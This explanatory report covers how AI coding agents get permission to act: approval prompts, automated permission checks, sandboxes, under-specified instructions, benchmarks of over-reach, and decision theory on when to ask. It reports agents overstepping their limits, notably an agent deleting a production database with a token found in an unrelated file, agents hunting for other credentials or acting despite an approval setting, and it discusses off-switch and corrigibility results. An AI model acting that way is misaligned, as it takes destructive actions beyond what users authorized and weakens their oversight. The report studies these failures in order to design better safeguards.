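# How AI agents get permission to act: incomplete instructions, changing intent, and human and automated approval

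## How does an AI agent get permission to act?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it judges the task finished. Agents edit files, run commands, send email and spend money for people who have often described the task in a single sentence. A permission system is the software around an agent that allows each action, blocks it, or refers it for a decision before it runs. In programming agents, the user used to make that decision. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added a second model that can decide in the user's place, and new interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now use one by default.

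### The loop and the gate

The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, turns that text into actions. The software sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one concrete action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

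In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The agent chose all five tool calls itself, since the user's one-sentence request didn't specify any of them.

Because the model can only request an action, other software can intervene before the action is executed. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, place the authorization gate after the agent proposes an action and before the action affects the outside world. Once it has done so, nobody can cancel the action, and correcting its effects takes another action. A refusal needn't end the task. The model receives the refusal as the result of its call, and typically tries another approach or reports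 that it could not proceed.

Refusing can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the deposit without getting to weigh the loss of privacy against the money.

Ordinary software also has permission gates, but its permissions apply to a known user and a known object or transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool outputs and model-written arguments can all come between the user's request and the final action. At the gate, a person or an automated system has to connect a precise command back to a loose request.

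### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers who use the version-control system Git keep separate lines of work on the same code, called branches. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine, while others are on a server the team shares. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the ones that look old, and prepares a command to delete them.

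Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, adapts this case from a real one in the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. The log also records attempts to run migrations against a production database and an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

Nobody had hijacked these agents. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. This report usually calls this over-reach, meaning an action outside the authorization scope (the set of actions and targets the user has permitted), taken without hostile purpose while pursuing the user's task. Anthropic distinguishes this from honest mistakes about an action's blast radius, meaning how much it can affect and how hard it is to undo. For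 instance, an agent might believe that a branch is its own when it belongs to a colleague. The branch deletion could be over-reach or an honest mistake, and the command would look the same in both cases.

### Who decides, and when

Six arrangements are in common use. Most products combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user | Immediately before each action |
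| Plan approval | The user | Once, before the work begins |
| Standing rule | The user or an administrator | In advance, for a whole class of actions |
| Automated permission check | A second model | Immediately before each action that reaches it |
| Sandbox | Whoever set the boundary | In advance; the operating system enforces it during the action |
| No checks | The agent alone | As it chooses the action |

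The permission prompt is the oldest of these in Claude Code. When Anthropic introduced its automated check on March 24, 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default in which Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command. A user in the branch case would see the delete command and could refuse it. But someone who has to approve dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

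When an agent works from an approved plan, the user makes a decision before the agent starts making changes. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic documents it, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses whether to have the automated check review the steps that follow or to approve each edit by hand. An accepted plan that includes the line "remove stale branches" may still not specify which branches to remove.

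A standing rule marks a class of actions in advance as "allow", "ask" or "never". In Claude Code, a "never" rule applies even in the mode that skips other checks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that an "ask" rule still leaves the user to decide on each covered action at run time. "Allow" rules tend to become broad. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an "allow" rule for shell commands. It reported that 5% had allowed all shell commands and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can run other commands. A rule that someone added to run a test script could therefore also allow a script that deletes branches. Claude Code suspends rules this broad while its automated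 check is on.

That check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, first applies any matching rules, with some exceptions. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder without review, and sends nearly everything else to a second model. OpenAI's version is narrower. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewing agent in Codex sees only actions that would have needed approval anyway, and the user remains the reviewer unless someone changes the setting. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which may lead it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Determining what a user has authorized is itself a hard problem for a reviewing model.

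A sandbox limits what an action can reach, without judging the action itself. By default, Codex runs commands with no network access and lets them write only in the current workspace. Deleting a branch on a server needs the network, so the agent would have to ask to leave the sandbox. It would also have to ask before deleting the user's own local branches, because Codex keeps the folder where Git stores them read-only. The sandbox enforces these limits firmly, but it doesn't distinguish a colleague's work from branches the user no longer needs.

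Finally, a user can switch off the permission checks. Anthropic recommends this only in isolated environments such as containers, but it found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks bypassed. Even then, Claude Code normally still prompts the user or denies the action in a few cases, such as when it recognizes a command to delete the whole home directory. It also has an opposite setting for unattended runs, which denies any action that would otherwise prompt the user.

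The table deliberately omits written instructions. Many teams keep a file of guidance that the agent reads at the start of each session, which might include a line forbidding it to touch the server. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls such a line advisory, whereas permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation are enforced controls. He considers confusing the two the most common cause of loss of control.

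### The range of designs

Researchers have also proposed many designs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 and tried five commercial agents. They looked only at designs that let each user have their own policy, because the right permissions differ from person to person. For example, a product-wide rule might let an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would not suit a traveller who books through a small specialist service, or one who never wants to share passport details.

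The proposed designs differ widely in how the user states a policy, how the system turns that statement into an internal rule, and what enforces the rule. Six let users write policies in ordinary language, and one accepts arbitrary program code. Five don't require the user to state a policy and instead have a model predict it from the request or its context.

Three aims recur across the 21 designs. Twelve try to keep the user's effort low, eleven define their policies formally, and twelve enforce them deterministically, which for Michael and Roesner means that conventional code or the user decides, without a model. Five designs combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with formal policies, but none achieves all three aims. Michael and Roesner think that, given these overlaps, a design could technically achieve all three, and they may be right. But a design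 that asks little of users usually gets loose wording from them, or none, and something has to translate that into an exact rule. If a model does the translating, the system may reliably enforce the wrong rule.

The researchers also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026. In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot had a setting named "Needs approval", but under it Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft is a minor action, but a user who picks "Needs approval"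 would reasonably expect to approve it themselves. The researchers could observe these closed products only from the outside, and the products change fast, so the details may be out of date.

Only six of the 21 research designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. The commercial products did better, though Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users revoke access to a folder during a session that already had it.

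Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins, and similarly concluded that the mechanisms in use leave people with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites their review.

### What "intent" can mean

Designers of these systems often say that an action should match the user's intent, but "intent" can mean several things. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is a system's interpretation of that request. An operational intent certificate is a record of permitted actions, targets and limits that software can enforce. For the branch request, the expressed intent is the user's four-word instruction. The inferred intent might be "delete every branch that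 nobody has touched for ninety days". The certificate might permit deletion of eleven named branches on the user's own machine and nothing else.

The point of the record is that an agent's credentials are usually much broader than any one request. An organization may give an agent the power to read records and to export them in bulk, because some jobs need both. If the user asks it to show this period's records and summarize anomalies, Zhu and Wang's certificate allows reading and summarizing, limits the data to the current period, and rules out exports and changes. Their governing rule is

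$$P_{session}(u) \preceq P_{static}(a)$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $a$ is the application through which the agent acts, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". A request can narrow the standing permissions and can never widen them. For a request such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", they issue two certificates. One covers the search. The other comes into being only after the user has picked a record and confirmed its deletion.

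Even under this rule, a certificate can stay within the agent's standing permissions and still exceed what the user asked for if the system misread the request. In 306 end-to-end trials with language models on synthetic tasks, Zhu and Wang recorded no completed unsafe action. Their system did accept unsafe requests at rates between 9% and 27%, but only as drafts that never ran. They name the precision of the certificates as the main remaining bottleneck.

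Bhatia and Neuman think that no engineering will close this gap entirely. Software can check afterwards whether an action stayed under budget or touched only permitted files, because those questions have yes-or-no answers. Whether the action was what the user wanted has no such answer, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and later feedback depends partly on how things turned out. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard for agent purchases that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They find the engineering sound where the standard cryptographically binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. But the standard also carries the user's open-ended instructions, and no cryptography can verify that a purchase fulfils them.

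A user who wants a result has not necessarily authorized every way of getting it. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The user surely wanted the task done, but had not offered those tokens. Anthropic therefore instructs its checking model to check whether the user authorized the action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

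Taken literally, that standard would stop nearly all useful work. The user who asked the agent to fix the failing tests never mentioned running them, but nobody would call running them over-reach. A request implicitly permits only some of the steps an agent might take to fulfill it, and its wording often doesn't show which.

The branch request falls in that uncertain area. "Old" might mean merged, abandoned or inactive for a month, and "branches" might or might not include those on the server. How sure should the agent be before it deletes anything, and if it should ask, should it ask at once or after drawing up a list? The user might not read forty branch names before clicking yes. A checking model might block a deletion that the user has just approved, or allow one that the user would have refused. Even after the user approves the list, a colleague might push new work to one of the branches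 on it, or the user might write, halfway through the deletions, that the release branches should stay.

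## What do users leave out of their instructions, and what do agents do then?

People usually write to an agent as they would to a colleague who already knows the project. A colleague asked to "clean up old branches" would probably know which branches are no longer in use and which belong to someone else. The agent has to work this out from the request, the files and the output of its tools.

Users leave out instructions partly from haste, but also because a request describes a result, and they write it before knowing which steps the work will take. Nobody can list in advance every command that tidying up might involve, and a list of the commands it shouldn't involve would be even longer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a test of over-reach on harmless tasks, notes that users rarely say which actions are off-limits, so the agent must infer the limits from context.

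### What real requests contain

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a detail such as a link or a date. For example, a user might report that the server crashes on empty input and ask for a fix. Only 5% of requests included the behaviour the user wanted from a bug fix or the reason for a new feature.

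Standard tests of coding agents take their tasks from polished problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and only 7% of those tasks are as bare as the typical real request. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of them to match what users write, the share that seven models solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers looked only at the first message of each session, and some users surely add details later.

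Their labels cover problems, reasons and technical details, but not limits on what the agent may do. Stating those limits seems to matter a good deal. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in the *Overeager Coding Agents* test, removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent was matching a pattern in the scope sentence rather than working out the boundaries from the task itself. That may be too strong, since the rate was still only 17.1% without the sentence, and the context must have supplied some of the boundary. But users who leave out the limits rely on the agent to infer them, and in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), a study of automated permission checks,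 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions depended on rules absent from both the requests and earlier tool outputs.

### Two ways to classify the gaps

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model of access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In this model, whether an action is authorized depends on who is acting, what the action is, which object it affects and the environment it takes place in. The agent always acts for the same user, so an instruction can leave open the action, the target or the blast radius (how much the action could affect).

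The branch request leaves all of them open. "Clean up" could mean deleting the branches, archiving them or just listing them. The target is open because it's unclear which branches count as "old", and the blast radius is open because it's unclear whether the agent should touch the server.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) arrived at a different list by noting which missing information made agents fail or produce inconsistent results in 33 simulated workplace tasks. The examples come from their paper.

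| Gap | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | Rules, thresholds or limits | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

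The lists overlap but serve different purposes. Before a permission system lets a command run, it needs the action, its target and how much damage it could do. An agent needs the goal, constraints, inputs and context to finish the job properly. It can have enough information to finish the job but not enough to tell whether it is allowed to take the steps involved.

### An experiment with 2,208 instructions

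Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to see what agents do when an instruction leaves these things open. It covers 69 kinds of task in building, releasing and running software, such as deleting stale branches, clearing a build cache, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

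For each task they wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then generated 31 other versions by swapping parts of the wording. The versions vary in three respects:

- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states the exact action, while the vaguer ones drop the context and add hints that the system is live.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique full name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
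- Blast radius has two levels. The wording places the operation either in a contained setting or in a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, and 69 × 32 = 2,208 instructions in all. The files, the tools and the correct outcome stay the same across all 32, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the instruction. This also means the higher stakes exist only in the wording.

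After each run, a script compares the environment with its earlier state and checks the log of actions. It records whether the agent performed the intended action on the intended object, whether it acted on any other object ($W$), and whether it went further than the task required, for example with a broader or more destructive command ($O$). A safe success requires the intended action with neither kind of violation. An agent that deletes the right branch along with a neighbouring one has crossed a boundary, even though it did what the user asked. Over a set of runs $\mathcal{R}$, the rate of boundary violations is

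$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{1}[W_r \lor O_r]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if run $r$ had either violation and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested three models in OpenCode, an open coding agent, and then tested two of them again in their makers' own products. They switched confirmations off throughout, so the results measure the agents' own restraint. In ordinary use, a permission prompt or an automated check might have stopped some of these commands.

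Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. As a share of all runs, violations ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract describes the higher range as a share of all runs, while its introduction counts only runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results support the introduction. Every run with an action counts as either a safe success or a violation, so those two rates add up to the share of runs in which the agent acted. Codex had 15.5% safe successes and 32.6% violations, so it acted in 48.1% of runs, and 32.6 / 48.1 is 67.8%.

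| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary (all runs) | Crossed a boundary (runs that acted) | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
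| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Which system looks worst also depends on whether boundary crossings are measured across all runs or only when the system acted. DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in more runs than any other configuration, mainly because it nearly always acted. When it acted, it was no more likely to cross a boundary than Claude Code. Codex acted much less often, but two thirds of its actions crossed a boundary.

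Results worsened most when the target was unclear. Among runs in which an agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% at the vaguest level, and actions on a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vaguer intent lowered safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what loose wording means if the words could refer to only one thing.

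Part of the fall for unclear targets follows from the test's design. If "the old one" fits several branches equally well, an agent that picks one can only be right by luck. But the agents could have not acted, and they still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% with a unique target.

Describing the stakes as higher barely changed how often agents acted. Across all configurations, they acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. This test is weaker than the other two because it has only two levels and doesn't change the environment.

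The kind of system the agent worked on mattered much more. When a task changed one bounded object, such as a branch or a build file, agents exceeded the necessary scope in about 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the area of work. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. Those tasks use shared systems, so an edit meant for one service can affect others that the user never mentioned.

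The exact rates probably don't apply to current products, because Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models that newer ones have surpassed. Ji and colleagues also give each task a single correct outcome, so an agent that found a defensible alternative may have lost credit for it.

### Why agents ask about targets

An agent that doesn't act may ask a question, refuse, or stop after describing a plan. Agents refused outright in no more than 2.5% of runs in any configuration. They often asked questions in some configurations, but mostly about one kind of gap in the instructions.

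Agents asked more often when an instruction identified its target less clearly, but the rate did not rise steadily as intent became vaguer. Claude Code asked in 30% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 34% and 63% at the next two levels, and 50% at the vaguest. For blast radius, the rates were 42% and 47%, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

Their explanation is that a missing target is easy to ask about. The agent can list the branches, see that four fit the description and ask which one the user means. When the whole aim is vague, the agent has no such list to offer, so it tends to guess or to stop without asking. A large blast radius is a sign of danger, but the user may have already named the action and the target, so the agent has no missing fact to ask for.

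This interpretation of the pattern seems plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately. Clarifying questions are also different from requests for approval. If a user names a production database and says to delete it, there may be nothing to clarify, but it would still be sensible to confirm before deleting it. An agent would normally get that confirmation through a permission prompt, which this experiment didn't have.

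The model and the surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

### Missing facts and missing limits

Most research on incomplete instructions measures whether the agent completes the task. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used a language model to rewrite software problems from a standard benchmark with one to three kinds of information removed. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of 700 of the rewritten tasks, compared with 43.8% of the full versions.

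To estimate which omissions mattered most, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained models to predict success from the kinds of information present. They then computed Shapley values, which estimate how much each factor contributes by averaging over combinations of the others. Error information, such as a crash message, had the highest average value at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), the expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). Error messages may help so much because they often identify the file or function at fault. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking. They also used only one coding model.

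Kim and colleagues found a somewhat different order. In their tests, stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the software environment made no measurable difference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues never removed the description of the failure itself, which was the most valuable item in the other study. They measured only what helps once the agent already knows what went wrong.

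Both studies score the agent by running tests on its code, so they provide little evidence about permission. The agent is more likely to fail those tests if the user forgets to include an error message. But if the user forgets to say that a folder is off-limits, the tests can pass whether or not the agent opened it.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs, and prepared seven versions of each. One version is complete, and each of the other six makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes inputs, and constraints are what the agent may do, what it may access and what it must preserve. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

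In one task, the full instruction is to give a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version replaces this with a request for a suitable summary, and the missing-goal version identifies the file but omits what to produce. Huang and colleagues always judged the result against the full instruction, including any rules the agent had not seen.

| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
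|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task as often as with complete instructions, but no run both completed it and stayed within the intended constraints. Users who leave out the goal will usually find out quickly, because the work comes back wrong or unfinished, but those who leave out a constraint may get the result they wanted and never learn what the agent did to produce it.

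The 4.7% is better read as a measure of how much the removed wording had restrained the agents than as a measure of disobedience, since the request no longer stated the rules. It also doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately put restricted tools within reach, including some that open protected information. In one scheduling task, the sentence they removed was the only warning against such access.

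Missing information lowered overall success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. This seems to conflict with an observation by Pu and colleagues. In their tests, vague wording such as "the file" could be particularly hard for agents because it often led them to a confident but wrong assumption. When the detail was missing, an agent might notice and ask about it.

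Part of the difference may arise because nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete. Huang and colleagues also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if they had received the full instructions whenever they asked a question. Estimated success was higher with missing goals (36.6%) than with ambiguous ones (31.6%), but it was still lower with missing context or constraints than with ambiguous versions of each. With missing constraints, it rose only from zero to 3.2%. Whether asking is worthwhile in general also depends on how disruptive the interruption is.

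### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing.

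The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, with no confirmation step, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups stored with it appeared to be gone too.

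*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of who they were. Crane wrote the post before anyone knew whether the data could be saved, and later confirmed that it had been recovered.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its written instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them, and Crane cites this rule as a safeguard that failed. As quoted, the rule refers to Git commands such as a forced push, so read literally, it might not cover deleting a storage volume. In any case, the rule was only text in the model's instructions, and nothing in the software enforced it.

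Nothing enforced the boundary between staging and production either. Ji and colleagues mention the case as one where the instruction failed to enforce the staging scope, but a clearer instruction might not have been enough. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what led to the command. But if this one is accurate, an order to stay in staging would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent already assumed it was doing so. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped the command whatever the agent assumed.

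Crane and Railway disagree about whether a more limited token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that users could already limit a token to one project and even one environment, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its job required.

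Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by a program, including the agent's, took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

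## When does an agent know enough to act without asking?

Agents act on guesses about what the user wants. An agent asked to fix failing tests guesses that it may run them, and a wrong guess would waste a few seconds. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent needs to be far more confident before deleting a database than before running tests, because a mistake could do far more harm. Simple decision theory shows how the confidence required depends on the stakes.

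### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Suppose a user has told an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent has settled on a reading of "old". Let $p$ be the chance that this reading is right, $B$ the benefit to the user if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. An agent that acts without asking can expect, on average,

$$pB - (1-p)L$$

Let $c$ be the cost of asking, including the interruption and any delay. If a clarifying question always recovers the right action, an agent that asks can expect $B - c$. Asking is better when

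$$B - c > pB - (1-p)L$$

which rearranges to $(1-p)(B+L) > c$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{B+L}$$

The sum $B + L$ appears because, when the agent guesses wrong, the user suffers the damage and also doesn't get the result.

For example, deleting the right branches might save the user 10 minutes, while deleting a colleague's branch would take the user 50 minutes to repair and answering a question would take 1 minute. The threshold is then 1 − 1/60, or 0.983, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask. Asking has an expected benefit of 9 minutes, compared with 4 for acting without asking.

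The threshold depends on the circumstances. If nobody can restore the lost work and $L$ is 500, the agent needs to be 99.8% sure. If the user is asleep and a question would hold up the work, so $c$ is 8, the threshold falls to 86.7% and the same agent should go ahead.

An answer doesn't always remove the agent's uncertainty. If the agent would be right with probability $q$ after hearing the answer, the condition for asking becomes $(q-p)(B+L) > c$. An agent that asks "Shall I delete the old branches?" and hears "Yes, the old ones" learns nothing about which branches to delete, so $q$ equals $p$ and asking wasted a minute.

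Ronald Howard set out the underlying idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth as much as it improves a decision, so a fact that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing, however much it reveals. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would only teach it something about the user.

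### When a request for approval is worth making

A permission prompt can do less than a clarifying question, because the person can only stop the action. If the agent was right, approval leads to what would have happened anyway. If it was wrong, the person catches the error with some probability $r$, and a refusal prevents the loss without producing the result the user wanted. An agent that requests approval can expect

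$$pB - (1-p)(1-r)L - c$$

Comparing this with acting unasked, the request is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,r\,L > c$$

With the same numbers and a person who catches every error, the left side is 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5, well above the cost of 1. If the person catches only 13.6% of errors, a rate from a user study of approvals, the left side falls to 0.68, which is below the cost, so the prompt is not worth showing.

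An irreversible action does not always justify a prompt, because the agent could also leave the branches alone. Raising $L$ to 500 does bring the left side to 6.8, even with the inattentive person, but the formula only compares a prompt with acting unasked.

| What the agent does | Expected value, L = 50 | Expected value, L = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 4.0 | −41.0 |
| Requests approval, r = 0.136 | 3.7 | −35.2 |
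| Requests approval, r = 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Asks a clarifying question that settles the matter | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the stakes are higher, asking for approval from someone who rarely catches errors is better than acting without asking, but much worse than not acting. A developer who adds a confirmation step to an irreversible action, and then lets the agent attempt that action more freely, could easily make things worse.

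Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research did this kind of calculation for software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and could offer to schedule meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. The comparison gives two probability thresholds. The system should do nothing below the lower one, act above the higher one, and ask in between.

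In the branch example with $L$ at 50 and an attentive approver, asking for approval is the best of Horvitz's three options whenever the agent is between 10% and 98% sure. With an approver who catches 13.6% of errors, that middle range shrinks to between about 83% and 85%. Below the range, the agent should leave the branches alone, and above it, the agent should act without asking.

### The off-switch game

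Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) while studying when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U_a$, is uncertain to the robot and known to the human. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. The human lets it proceed with probability $\pi^H(U_a)$. The value of deferring to the human is

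$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

The first term is the value the robot can expect if the human decides, and the second is the most it can expect on its own. A human who never errs allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. In the branch example, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring to such a person is worth 9 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so $\Delta$ is 5, as in the approval formula.

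The robot's incentive to defer, $\Delta$, comes entirely from its uncertainty. If it is sure the action is good, it expects the human to agree, so $\Delta$ is zero.

Human error can make $\Delta$ negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi^H(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a noisier human, which makes deferring less valuable. Past some point, a robot that expects to do good is better off acting alone. How much noise the robot should tolerate depends on how uncertain it is.

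People who approve actions also make mistakes in both directions. If the person stops a share $f$ of the good actions, and acting unasked would beat doing nothing, the value of deferring in the branch example is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r\,L - p\,f\,B$$

With $r$ at 0.136, this is 0.68 if the person rejects no good actions and 0.23 if they reject 5% of them. At 8% it is slightly negative, so the agent would do better to act without asking even if asking took no time or effort.

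The assumption that people err mostly over small matters probably makes permission prompts look better than they are. It makes sense if the human can see how much is at stake, but a command that deletes an abandoned branch looks much like one that deletes a colleague's work, so a person may be no more careful with the second. The human in the game also knows the action's true value. A real user may know exactly which branches matter and still not know what the command on the screen will do.

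### What the arithmetic leaves out

These formulas take $p$ as given, but an agent has to estimate it. The threshold in the branch example is 0.983, so the agent must be able to distinguish a 97% chance of being right from a 99% chance. An agent that is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time will act every time, which takes an average of 5 more minutes of the user's time per decision than asking would.

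Agents don't seem to be close to that kind of precision. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents facing the vaguest targets still acted more often than not, and fewer than one in ten of those runs were safe successes. At those odds, asking would have been better even if mistakes did no damage, unless the interruption was nearly as bad as leaving the task undone. Either the agents greatly overestimated $p$ or they weren't weighing acting against asking. The off-switch game also depends on accurate estimates. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its designers give it a mistaken model of what the human values.

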